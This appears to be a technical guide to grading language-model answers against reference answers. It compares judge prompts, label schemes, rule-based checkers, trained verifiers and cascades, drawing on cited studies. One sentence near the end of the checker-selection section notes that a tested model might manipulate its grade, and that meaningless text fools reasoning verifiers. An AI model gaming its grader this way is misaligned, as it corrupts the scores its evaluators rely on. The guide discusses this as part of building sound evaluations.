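The SimpleQA prompt contains 14 graded examples, all answers to the question about Obama's children. Keeping the question fixed is a good idea because the examples then show more clearly how hedging, omissions and errors change the grade.

Examples can also contradict the rules. OpenAI's prompt accepts "1.75" when the reference is a height of 1.73 m, to show that an answer may leave out the unit. But 1.75 is wrong under the prompt's own rule on significant figures. An evaluator should check each example against all the rules, not just the one it illustrates.

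The last part of the prompt specifies the output. OpenAI asks for the letter A, B or C, meaning correct, incorrect or not attempted, with no other text. Meta's version searches the judge's reply for any of those three letters. This works if the reply contains only the letter. If the judge writes "CORRECT" instead, a search that stops at the first match will find the C and record the answer as not attempted, and if it writes "NOT_ATTEMPTED", the search will find the A and record the answer as correct.

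Inspect avoids a similar problem by asking the judge to end with its grade in a fixed form and reading only the last grade in the reply. Any grade that the judge quotes from the response, or considers and rejects earlier, is ignored. Promptfoo recommends a structured record with separate fields for the reason, the score and the pass or fail verdict. If the reason is meant to inform the verdict, its field should come first, because a language model writes its output in order.

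The output format a judge is told to use can matter a good deal for small models. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two long answers. Telling Qwen2.5-3B, a model from 2024, to put its choice between tags raised its accuracy on the English questions from 49.6% to 59.7%. The same instruction raised the larger Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.6%.

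Some of the judge's replies will still be unreadable. Edgell and colleagues repeat the request once with an error message, while Inspect leaves the answer unscored and excludes it from the average. Excluding answers can distort the score if long or strange responses cause most of the failures, so evaluators should report the number of failures.

UK AISI advises setting the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero where the model allows it, and warns that some variation may remain. This advice doesn't suit every model. When Fan and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 59.6% to 2.7% on the English questions. Random guessing among the three options would score about 33%, so most of its replies were probably unusable.

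### Choosing the labels

The simplest scheme has two labels, either yes and no or correct and incorrect. The tested model's accuracy is the share of its answers labeled yes or correct. Inspect uses this scheme by default and can add a middle grade worth half a point.

Yes/no grading doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an admission of ignorance. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and 60 wrongly. Both score 40% under yes/no grading. SimpleQA adds a third label, "not attempted", which lets an evaluator see that the first model was right in 80% of its attempts and the second in only 40%. EvalScope's *SimpleQA*, the documentation for another evaluation toolkit, lists a separate measure for each label.

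OpenAI's open-source Evals repository contains a factuality template in which the judge picks one of five labels: the candidate answer's facts are a subset of the reference answer's, a superset of them, or the same; the two answers contradict each other; or they differ in ways that don't affect factual accuracy. The evaluator decides which labels count as a pass, and so can switch from a lenient rule to a strict one without running the judge again.

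RAGAS, a software library for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, has a measure called Answer Accuracy. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, describe how it works. A judge rates the match 0 for none, 2 for partial or 4 for exact. A second prompt presents the candidate and the reference in a different order, to reduce the effect of position. The final score is

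score = ½ (S₁/4 + S₂/4)

where S₁ and S₂ are the two ratings. Ratings of 4 and 2 give ½ (1 + 0.5) = 0.75.

Both ratings are worth keeping because the average can hide a disagreement between them. A score of 0.5 may come from two ratings of 2, which means the judge found a partial match both times, or from a 4 and a 0, which means its verdict depended on the order.

Han and colleagues used this scale with 54 judge models, none newer than 2025, on 1,994 answers that three people had also scored. The best judges reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.81 with the people, compared with 0.80 among the people. The scale can evidently work well, although the study didn't compare it with other scales.

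McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) use the finest scale, from 0 to 100, in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They ask GPT-4o-mini to rate how consistent a candidate answer is with the reference, and count answers rated above 70 as correct. They took the method from Lin and colleagues and added tags around the rating, because some of the earlier judge's replies had been hard to read. If a question has several references, they compare the candidate with each and keep the highest rating.

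Their prompt doesn't define any point on the scale. Its only example is a close paraphrase rated 100, so the meaning of a 60 or an 80 depends on the judge model. Changing the model could therefore change what the cut-off of 70 means. Promptfoo recommends describing each score level in words, and cites Databricks research in which scales with two or three points gave more consistent results than scales from 1 to 10. For short factual answers, a few defined labels seem better.

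### One date under five schemes

These choices can change the verdict on answers to the earlier question "When did the Berlin Wall fall?", which has the reference "9 November 1989". The table gives the verdicts that each prompt's wording seems to imply. A real judge could give different ones, especially where the prompt has no relevant rule.

| Candidate answer | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | Factuality template | RAGAS | 0–100, cut-off 70 |
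|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1989" | no | not attempted (disputable) | subset | 0.5 | unclear |
| "November 1989" | no | not attempted (disputable) | subset | 0.5 | unclear |
| "9 November 1989, a Thursday" | yes | correct | superset | 0.75 or 1 | pass |
| "9 or 10 November 1989" | no | incorrect | subset or contradictory | probably 0.5 | unclear |

"1989" fails under the Humanity's Last Exam grader because the judge must answer no if the two answers aren't equivalent. Under the factuality template, it is a subset of the reference answer, which may or may not count as a pass. The SimpleQA prompt could justify any of its three labels. "1989" fits the definition of not attempted, since it lacks important information but contradicts nothing. It is incorrect by analogy with the prompt's "Malia" example. A judge could also mark it correct, because a candidate needs only the information that the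 question asks for, and a year could be enough to answer "when". Changing the question to "On what date did the Berlin Wall fall?" would at least rule out the argument that a year is enough.

"November 1989" gets the same labels as "1989", although it is more informative. Only the 0–100 scale is likely to distinguish them. If the judge gave "1989" a 60 and "November 1989" an 80, the cut-off would fall between them, but the prompt doesn't require those scores.

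The answer "9 November 1989, a Thursday" passes easily because these prompts allow extra detail. RAGAS might still deduct something. If the judge rates the match 4 in one order but 2 in the other because the reference has no weekday, the score is 0.75. Thursday is correct, but if the candidate had said Friday, a judge that only compared the answer with the reference might well have accepted it, because the reference doesn't give a weekday.

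The SimpleQA rule on alternatives makes "9 or 10 November 1989" incorrect, and the Humanity's Last Exam grader rejects it as ambiguous. The factuality template has no rule for hedging. Strictly, the answer is a subset of the reference, because it is less precise and is true whenever the reference is true. But a judge that focuses on "10 November" could just as reasonably call it a contradiction.

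A few extra lines would settle all four cases:

> Compare only the final answer with the reference answer. Do not solve the question yourself or correct the reference. Accept any date format, but the day, month and year must all match the reference. Accept extra details unless they contradict the reference. If any part of the date is wrong, or the answer gives more than one date, the verdict is "incorrect". If the date lacks the day or the month but the rest is right, the verdict is "incomplete". If the answer gives no date, the verdict is "not attempted". End with the verdict on a line of its own.

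The first two candidates are now incomplete, the third is correct and the fourth is incorrect. The evaluator can count incomplete answers as failures in the main score and still report them separately.

### Long reference answers

A single label conveys little when the reference is a paragraph. One exam question in LFQA-E asks for the types of white blood cell and their percentages. The reference divides five types of cell into two groups and gives a normal range for each type. An evaluator could split the reference into ten points, five for the groupings and five for the ranges. A response that classifies every cell type correctly but omits the percentages would earn half the points, whereas a yes/no judge would reject it.

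Edgell and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this method. Each task has a list of criteria with weights from −10 to +10, and the judge decides on one criterion at a time. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. In one task, a learner asks why speaking English in front of people causes panic. The positive criteria, such as explaining the anxiety (+8) and offering strategies (+7), add up to 40. A response that meets all of them except the strategies scores 33/40, or 83%. If it is also culturally insensitive, which carries −10, the score falls to 23/40, or 58%.

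For open-ended tasks like this, the reference is one good answer among many. Edgell and colleagues tell the judge to treat it as a guide and that other approaches may be valid. Their data support this caution. Teachers and other practitioners judged that the reference answers met only 80.9% of the criteria. In a blind comparison, they preferred the references to responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 just 51.3% of the time.

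Fan and colleagues tested how well judges use long references. Their dataset, LFQA-E, has 1,618 questions in English and Chinese, taken from an internet forum and from exams, and 7,323 pairs of responses. For each pair, human annotators picked out the key information in the reference, looked for it in both responses, and chose the better response or declared a tie. Each comparison took about seven minutes. The judge models received the same reference and three options.

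GPT-5, the most accurate single model in the study, agreed with the annotators on 62.5% of the pairs. Three other people, all with doctorates, agreed with them on 79.9%. The models rarely recognized ties. GPT-4o, the best of the seven models that Fan and colleagues checked for this, identified only 9.2% of the ties in English and 14.6% in Chinese.

Most of the errors that Fan and colleagues examined were failures to pick out the key points or to discount irrelevant and incorrect material. For a question about why swear words exist and why using them feels good, GPT-4o chose the response that touched on more of the reference's topics, which the annotators considered a mistake. These results don't give the error rate of a judge that checks one response against a list of points, because the researchers selected pairs of similar quality, which are harder to choose between.

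Having a model break up the text isn't a reliable solution. Fan and colleagues also tried FineSurE, which checks individual facts, with GPT-4o as the judge. It agreed with the annotators on 45.4% of pairs, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt. It seems safer to have an expert write the list of required points once, when preparing the reference, than to have the judge work it out for every response.

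### Tests of wording

Many evaluators ask the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and Inspect does so by default. Edgell and colleagues tested whether this helps by having three models judge responses to 48 teaching tasks under different prompts, then comparing the verdicts with the majority view of human practitioners. The table shows the agreement as Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Reference, direct verdict | No reference, direct verdict | Reference, reasoning first |
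|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The reference improved agreement by about 0.05, and the reasoning prompt reduced it by about 0.16. The reasoning prompt also made verdicts less stable. In a smaller test, four models judged the same 76 criteria three times. When they had a reference and were asked for a direct verdict, they gave the same one all three times on an average of 98% of the criteria, compared with 83% when they reasoned first. Edgell and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the direct prompt because its verdicts never changed.

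Reasoning may not have caused all of this. The longer prompt also added definitions of pass and fail and three worked examples, and the experiment can't separate their effects from that of reasoning. The settings included a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens, so some judges may have reasoned privately even when the prompt asked for a direct verdict. The human standard was also noisy, since practitioners gave the same verdict on a criterion 89.8% of the time but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.36.

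Fan and colleagues found nearly the opposite on their English questions. When they told five judges to give only a final answer, all five became less accurate, by between 0.3 and 6.2 percentage points. On the Chinese questions, three improved and two got worse. The two studies' results may differ because of the task. Weighing two long responses against a long reference takes many comparisons, which a judge may handle better by writing them out, while checking a single narrow criterion takes much less work. Reasoning carries a further risk when the judge disagrees with the reference, because the judge may use it to argue for its own answer.

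The unstable verdicts also point to problems with the wording of criteria. Edgell and colleagues examined 101 cases in which a judge changed its verdict between runs. In 41, the response was close to the border between pass and fail, which better wording can't entirely fix. In 21, the criterion had more than one possible meaning. In another 10, it was unclear whether the response had to state something explicitly or could imply it. In 11, the judge confused a negative criterion with a positive one. That is an easy mistake when "true" means the response is *not* appropriate, so it would be clearer to ask whether the response "contains culturally insensitive material".

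Complicated grading procedures have done poorly in other tests. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared five methods using five models and four expert-graded benchmarks. A single rubric reduced the average error most consistently, by 9 to 25 percentage points. It did better than splitting up the criteria, asking a model to write the grading prompt, or optimizing the prompt automatically with the program DSPy. The last two methods often added noise or produced prompts that fit artificial test data too closely. Presenting the criteria as a list had no consistent advantage, though it may help small models or tasks with many criteria.

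This conflicts with Promptfoo's advice to give each criterion its own judge. Promptfoo mainly argues that separate verdicts show exactly what went wrong, which remains true even if they are less accurate overall. RAND's judges worked without reference answers. A reference might make separate criteria easier to check, because the judge can look up what each one requires. Edgell and colleagues had references and judged each criterion separately, but they didn't compare this with using one rubric for all the criteria, so their results don't show which method works better when the judge has a reference.

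The best wording varies with the task, so an evaluator should start with a short, direct prompt and add to it only if that improves agreement with human verdicts. To measure agreement, Promptfoo suggests labeling 30 to 50 varied examples by hand and keeping a separate set to test the final prompt. Otherwise, an evaluator can easily end up with a prompt that works well on the labeled examples but badly on new ones.

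## Choosing between rules, prompted models and trained verifiers

The best grading method depends mostly on the form of the answer. For some answers, a program works about as well as a language model, costs almost nothing to run and needs no carefully worded prompt. Since 2025, several research groups have also trained small models solely to compare answers with references.

### How a rule-based checker works

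In January 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released Math-Verify, a free program for checking mathematical answers. According to SourcePulse's *Math-Verify*, the program extracts the answer, converts it to a common form and compares it with the reference. For example, it might have to compare the reference 14 + 7√2 with a response that ends by giving the perimeter of a triangle as "14 + 7√2 inches".

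1. The program searches the response for a final answer, trying a list of text patterns in order of priority. Here it picks out 14 + 7√2 and leaves "inches" behind.
2. It normalizes the notation, for example by removing typesetting commands or turning 100% into 1.
3. It parses the result into an expression that SymPy, a Python library for algebra, can manipulate. The order of the two terms no longer matters.
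4. It compares this expression with the reference, both symbolically and numerically. After rounding, 0.333333 matches 1/3, and the set {1} ∪ {1, 4} matches {1, 4}.

The order of the inputs matters in the last step, as the *Math-Verify* documentation warns, so the evaluator must supply the reference first.

A checker accepts a correct answer only if every step works. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes an older checker that often failed at the first step, extracting the answer. It looked for the final answer in a fixed sentence ending "I hope it is correct", so it extracted nothing from the triangle response. Hugging Face replaced it with Math-Verify and rescored 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems. On average, models gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because they usually put their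 answers in a typeset box that the old checker couldn't read.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how many correct answers such programs still miss. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 responses from several models. They had GPT-4o compare each answer with the reference and treated its verdicts as correct. On a sample of 1,000 responses, some of them to general science questions, GPT-4o's agreement with two people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93.

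The researchers then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses from one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was at least 0.99 on mathematics. Recall, which is another name for sensitivity, was lower:

| Checker | Mathematics, average recall | Hardest mathematics set | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
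| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Verl mainly compares strings, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. All three did badly on general science, where answers take more varied forms. These programs sometimes reject correct answers because they don't use the question. One rejected "45°" when the reference was π/4, although the question asked for an angle and the two are equal.

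Recall also fell as the models answering the questions became stronger, so a rule-based score may understate how far a strong model is ahead of a weak one.

### Prompted judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model following instructions like those described above. It reads the whole response, finds the final answer, interprets the notation and compares the answer with the reference, so nobody has to list the acceptable formats in advance.

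But a prompted judge can also accept wrong answers, which rules rarely do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Stronger judges do much better than that. In *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 96.4% of 6,122 test responses. Grading them all cost $13.09, or about a fifth of a cent each. Asking for written reasoning raised the cost to $20.15 and the accuracy to 97.0%, but it slightly reduced accuracy on a second test set.

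### Trained verifiers

A trained verifier is a model fine-tuned on many examples, each containing a question, a reference, a response and a known verdict. It takes the same inputs as a prompted judge. It can be much smaller than a general-purpose judge, so an evaluator can run it on local hardware.

To train their verifier, xVerify, Chen and colleagues had 19 models answer questions from 24 datasets and selected 36,941 of the responses. GPT-4o labeled each response twice, using two different prompts. People checked the harder mathematics problems and every response that had received two different labels.

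The researchers then added variations by changing option letters to numerals, writing three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical reference, and rewording the sentences that stated final answers. This brought the training set to 43,204 examples, which they used to fine-tune 14 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on responses to questions from seven datasets not used in training. People labeled every response in the original test set.

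| Checker | Multiple choice | Mathematics | Short answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 45.1 | 87.7 | 52.8 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 95.4 | 94.8 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 96.1 | 91.9 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| xVerify, 14 billion parameters | 95.6 | 95.7 | 97.4 | 98.7 |

The smallest xVerify nearly matched GPT-4o outside mathematics. Math-Verify scored poorly in the other columns mostly because it was built for mathematics. A simple program written to read option letters would do far better on multiple choice.

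In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test called VerifierBench. They collected over 1.3 million responses from 53 models and had three Qwen2.5 models judge them. If all three gave the same verdict, the researchers discarded the response as too easy. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest several times with different prompts. Responses that got consistent verdicts went into the training pool, and people labeled about 5,000 of the others. After more filtering, 2,817 responses made up the test set.

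The researchers trained their verifier, CompassVerifier, on 54,420 examples from the training pool. They added 24,294 synthetic examples based on judges' common mistakes, and 18,118 in which DeepSeek-V3 rewrote a formula in an equivalent form. With both additions, the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on VerifierBench rose from 84.0% to 87.5%.

The next table breaks down the VerifierBench results by answer type. The scores are F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, calculated here from the precision and recall of the verdict "correct" instead of from shared words.

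| Answer type | Responses | GPT-4.1 | xVerify 8B | CompassVerifier 7B | CompassVerifier 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 891 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| Yes/no | 46 | 80.0 | 71.1 | 91.7 | 95.8 |
| Several parts | 281 | 44.7 | 51.3 | 75.0 | 89.2 |
| Short text | 354 | 64.7 | 28.1 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| Number | 434 | 31.6 | 36.3 | 67.5 | 74.7 |
| Sequence | 468 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 67.1 | 74.6 |
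| Formula | 343 | 22.9 | 24.8 | 61.2 | 71.4 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on sequences was 88.3%, which looks much better than its F1 of 43.3 only because most of the sequences were wrong.

These scores are a poor guide to ordinary grading because Liu and colleagues had removed the easy cases. GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.4% on VerifierBench but about 96% on both of Chen and colleagues' test sets. The comparison also favors CompassVerifier because its training data came from the same collection as the test and followed the same grading rules. Its lead was smaller on the hard part of VerifyBench, a separate benchmark, where the largest CompassVerifier reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for xVerify 8B and 81.8% for DeepSeek-V3. The prompted judges in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

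A trained verifier also comes with its developers' grading rules. CompassVerifier is trained to reject a formula that is equivalent to the reference but not fully simplified, if the question asked for simplification. It is also trained to reject a number that has more decimal places than the reference and rounds to a different value. An evaluator who prefers other rules can rewrite a prompted judge's instructions, but a trained verifier may not follow new ones. When Liu and colleagues gave xVerify the standard VerifyBench prompt, it failed to follow the instructions at all.

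### Agreement with another model

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap between rules and a trained verifier, but its figures measure agreement with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The verifier is a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Gemini's own answers and verdicts. On 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted as matching their references, a rule-based checker built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2%, and the trained verifier accepted 78.7%.

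These percentages measure agreement with Gemini. If Gemini had wrongly accepted 5,000 of the 50,000 answers, a perfect checker would agree with it only 90% of the time. The trained verifier had learned from Gemini's verdicts, so it may have repeated some of Gemini's mistakes, which would have raised its score. The test also can't detect a checker that is too lenient. It includes only answers Gemini accepted, so a program that accepted everything would score 100%.

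The rules did miss many correct answers, though. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the rule-based checker rejects "4.9 N·m" when the reference is 4.9 J, which is the same amount of work. Huang and colleagues' test took its general science questions from Ma and colleagues' dataset. Math-Verify's recall on those questions was 0.47 with GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, which is also poor but about twice 22.2%. The two studies graded different responses, so some of the difference may come from the answers rather than the model that set the standard.

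Huang and colleagues also tested Ma and colleagues' verifier on mathematics answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. Its average precision was 0.90 and its recall 0.86, compared with 0.67 and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model of similar size that had not been trained as a verifier. This comparison is better evidence that the training helped, because the verdicts came from a different model and the test included wrong answers.

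### Using rules first and a model second

Because rules rarely accept a wrong answer, an evaluator can trust their acceptances and send only their rejections to a model. Huang and colleagues call this a hybrid verifier, and it is a simple form of cascade. On their hardest mathematics dataset, it found more correct answers than either checker alone:

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 0.988 | 0.877 |
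| Ma and colleagues' verifier alone | 0.980 | 0.958 |
| Math-Verify, then the verifier | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The rules help most when the model is weak. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had a recall of 0.721 on the same dataset, partly because small models can overthink easy comparisons. Running the rule-based checker Math-Verify before the model raised recall to 0.903.

Suppose an evaluator uses a cascade to check 10,000 mathematics answers, of which 7,000 are correct. The rules accept 6,510 (93%) of the correct answers and 20 wrong ones, leaving 3,470 for the model to review. At the price Chen and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's direct verdicts, reviewing those answers costs $7.42, compared with $21.38 for all 10,000.

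Now suppose the model accepts 80% of the correct answers it reviews and 5% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the rules | 6,510 | 20 |
| Accepted by the model | 392 | 149 |
| Rejected by both | 98 | 2,831 |

The measured accuracy is 70.7% with the cascade, close to the true 70%, and would be 65.3% with the rules alone. The reduction in the model's work depends on how many answers the rules can accept. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 answers were correct, the rules would accept about 1,860 and reduce the model's work by less than a fifth. If their recall were 0.47, as on general science, the reduction would be about a third even with 7,000 correct answers.

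The cascade can't catch the 20 wrong answers that the rules accepted, because they never reach the model. A mistake in the rules may raise that number. Gupta and Joshi describe a cascade that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of 0.01% would have this effect. It would be harmless for a measured distance but wrong for a counting problem. A cascade also can't catch a wrong answer that matches a faulty reference.

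Since either checker can accept an answer, the second checker can't correct the rules' false acceptances and may add its own. It's therefore worth having a person or a strong judge review a small random sample of the answers the rules accepted.

### Which checker to use

The evidence supports different choices for different answer types. The table is for cases where the reference is sound and the evaluator will test the checker on some hand-graded answers.

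| Answer type | Suggested checker |
|---|---|
| Option letter, yes/no or fixed label | A program written for that format, with a model for responses it can't read |
| Number or formula in mathematics | Math-Verify, then a model for the answers it rejects |
| Scientific answer with units | A prompted judge or trained verifier that sees the question |
| Name, date or short phrase | A prompted judge, or a trained verifier if there are very many answers |
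| Sequence in a fixed order | A model to extract the sequence, then a program to compare it item by item |
| Several parts | A separate check of each part, using the row that fits it |
| Explanation or long answer | A prompted judge with a list of required points |

Combining the two methods works well for checking sequences. One VerifierBench question asks for 17 words in alphabetical order, and the response puts "octennial" before "ocean" but gets everything else right. A model can easily overlook the swap, but a program that has the list will always find it.

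For short text, a prompted judge is the better starting point because its instructions are easy to change. A trained verifier is more attractive when the evaluator has millions of answers to check or can't send them to an outside company. The choice also matters if the tested model might manipulate its grade. Huang and colleagues found that meaningless text fools verifiers that write out reasoning more easily than it fools xVerify, which gives only a verdict.

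### Fixing the version

Changing the checker can change models' scores even when the models themselves stay the same. When Hugging Face switched to Math-Verify, the top 20 models in mathematics changed order, and many models rose by 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard.

Even the settings of a single program can change its verdicts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which two configurations of one library disagreed on 49.9% of answers that were mathematically identical to their references. Some settings are easy to overlook, such as the default rounding, numerical precision and 30-second time limit in CAMEL-AI's version of Math-Verify.

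Without these details, other people can't reproduce a score. A user who couldn't match Hugging Face's published figures asked for the exact version of the code and the options used to run it, in a forum post titled *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*.

A company can also update the model behind a prompted judge without changing its name, or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues used dated versions, such as GPT-4.1 from April 14, 2025. A dated version prevents silent updates, but the company can still retire it. An evaluator who needs comparable scores for years should prefer a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy.

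The evaluator should record the judge's exact version, its prompt and settings, and the version of any program that extracts or compares answers. Saving the original responses is just as important. If the judge has to change, the evaluator can regrade the old responses with the new judge, so that last year's model and this year's are graded by the same judge.

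## Correct answers rejected and wrong answers accepted

Most false rejections happen because a correct answer looks different from the reference. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts one rule-based checker's false rejections in mathematics into seven classes with 31 subtypes. The table condenses this scheme and adds causes that matter more in other subjects.

| What differs | Reference | Correct answer that a checker may reject |
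|---|---|---|
| Notation and spacing | f(x) = 2 x | f(x)=2x |
| Equivalent form | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Units and rounding | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Name or alias | Bob Dylan | Robert Zimmerman |
| Language | any odd number of participants | odd |
| Level of detail | novels | the title of the novel |
| Correct extra content | a shell necklace | a shell necklace, bought on the last day of the trip |
| Failed extraction | 12 | "The total is 12", if the checker reads only typeset boxes |

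A checker can safely ignore some of these differences, such as a space around an equals sign. Whether others matter depends on the question. "18.8" is a complete answer only if the question makes clear that the unit is degrees. Saparina and Lapata describe a question about what some pupils were reading, which could call for either "novels" or the title of one book. Some of Xu and colleagues' examples are also debatable. They treat 1.3% as correct when the reference is 1.27%, but that answer would be wrong if the question asked for two decimal places.

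A checker can reject a correct answer if it has no rule for converting the answer into the form used in the reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference is 1/3. Xu and colleagues found the same problem with a column of numbers rewritten as a row, and with formulas that used n instead of k for an arbitrary whole number.

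Correct answers in Xu and colleagues' data were rejected most often because of language, meaning ordinary words in the answer or the reference. Formatting was the next most common cause, followed by notation. A program built to compare formulas may not recognize that "1 and 3" is the same answer as "1,3". Regional conventions add to the problem, since many countries write 3.14 as "3,14".

When extraction fails, the checker never compares the right piece of text with the reference. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) put "The answer is" before correct answers, and three mathematics checkers accepted only 28% to 49% of them. Xin doesn't call this a defect, because some checkers expect another program to extract the answer first. But an evaluator who doesn't know that will still get false rejections.

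Errors can also occur after the judge grades the answer. The grading program in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) accepts verdicts only in a structured format, so it rejects the bare word "CORRECT". A score of zero may therefore mean a wrong answer, an unreadable verdict or a failed request. The judge's raw replies are unavailable, so nobody can work out how many zeros were mistakes.

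### How many correct answers rules reject

Xu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. They kept the 226,000 responses that gave a final answer in the required format but failed Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Grok 3 mini, regraded these responses and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers read 200 of the responses that both models accepted and found only one mistake.

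The 38.5% figure leaves out the correct answers that Prime Verifier accepted, so it isn't the share of all correct answers that Prime Verifier rejected. Four attempts at each problem make about a million responses. If nearly all the responses outside the 226,000 were correct and accepted, Prime Verifier rejected about 10% of the correct answers. The true share is probably higher, because some of those other responses had no readable answer.

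The error rate also varied between problem sets. More than half of the rejected responses to one set of Chinese school problems were correct. A difference in scores between that set and another could therefore reflect the form of the answers more than the model's ability.

When developers use a checker's verdicts to train a model, false rejections also do harm by withholding the reward for correct work. In Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of responses on average. Early in training, it marked every response wrong for 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for 35%.

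To reduce wrong rejections, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a small model that reviews only the answers the rules reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, using it in training raised the resulting model's scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Xu and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers TinyV accepts, so it's unclear how far it replaces wrong rejections with wrong acceptances.

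Xin measured false rejections without a person or a model judging which answers were correct. The method rewrites a reference answer in a way that can't change its meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so any checker that rejects the result has made a mistake. Xin applied 43 kinds of change, including some that deliberately made the answer wrong, to 4,990 reference answers. The table shows how four checkers handled the rewrites that kept the meaning.

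| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spacing and punctuation (74.1% of failures) |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spacing and punctuation (93.0%) |
| A cascade ending in the algebra library SymPy | 87.3% | Crashes on fractions not in lowest terms (52.0%) |
| A string-based checker from DeepSeek's mathematics work | 95.2% | Spacing and punctuation (50.3%) |

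Both settings of Math-Verify accepted ½ in typeset form but rejected it when a full stop or line break followed. A program can easily fix this by removing punctuation and line breaks from the end of an answer before comparing it. Removing every space would be riskier, since it would turn the mixed number "6 1/64" into "61/64".

The SymPy cascade never rejected an equivalent rewrite that it managed to read. All its failures were crashes, which count as false rejections only if the evaluator records a crash as a wrong answer. (This is the checker that accepted answers off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more.)

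These percentages don't predict how many answers each checker would reject in an ordinary evaluation. Models rarely write some of the forms that Xin tested, and Math-Verify did much better on the real mathematics responses that Huang and colleagues collected. The comparison between checkers is also slightly uneven, because Xin scored each one only on the forms it is supposed to handle. Xin created 2,000 of the references to cover rare forms, but the range was still wide without them, from 57.5% to 88.3%.

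### When a judge doesn't recognize a rewording

Language models handle everyday wording better, but a small one may still reject an unusual paraphrase. Saparina and Lapata compared two judges from 2025, Qwen3 4B and the much larger Qwen3 235B, on several sets of answers. Their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average. When they disagreed, the small judge was usually stricter and tended to reject rewordings that weren't obvious.

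Saparina and Lapata chose the small judge because it was fast and cheap, which seems reasonable given such a small difference. The small judge could still bias a comparison between models. A model trained on a benchmark's own answers will tend to phrase its answers like the references, while an equally accurate model with a different style will lose more points to a judge that marks down unfamiliar wording.

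Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on reworded answers in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*. They gave Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from 2024, students' short answers to science questions, along with reference answers and a rubric. They then used a program to alter the students' answers by adding typing errors, inserting words, paraphrasing or swapping in synonyms. Synonyms reduced the judge's agreement with the human grades most, while paraphrases made almost no difference.

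The judge may have been right to reject some of these reworded answers, which weakens the evidence of false rejection. Deng and colleagues looked closely at two of the rejected answers and found that the new words could change the meaning or break the grammar. A test like this needs a person to confirm that each reworded answer is still correct.

A judge may reject a good answer because the wording is unfamiliar, because the answer conflicts with the judge's information, or because the reference is incomplete. *Mnemosyne* (2025) reports that a judge rejected the answer "Mechanical Engineering" although the conversation supported it.

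### Partly correct, hedged and vague answers

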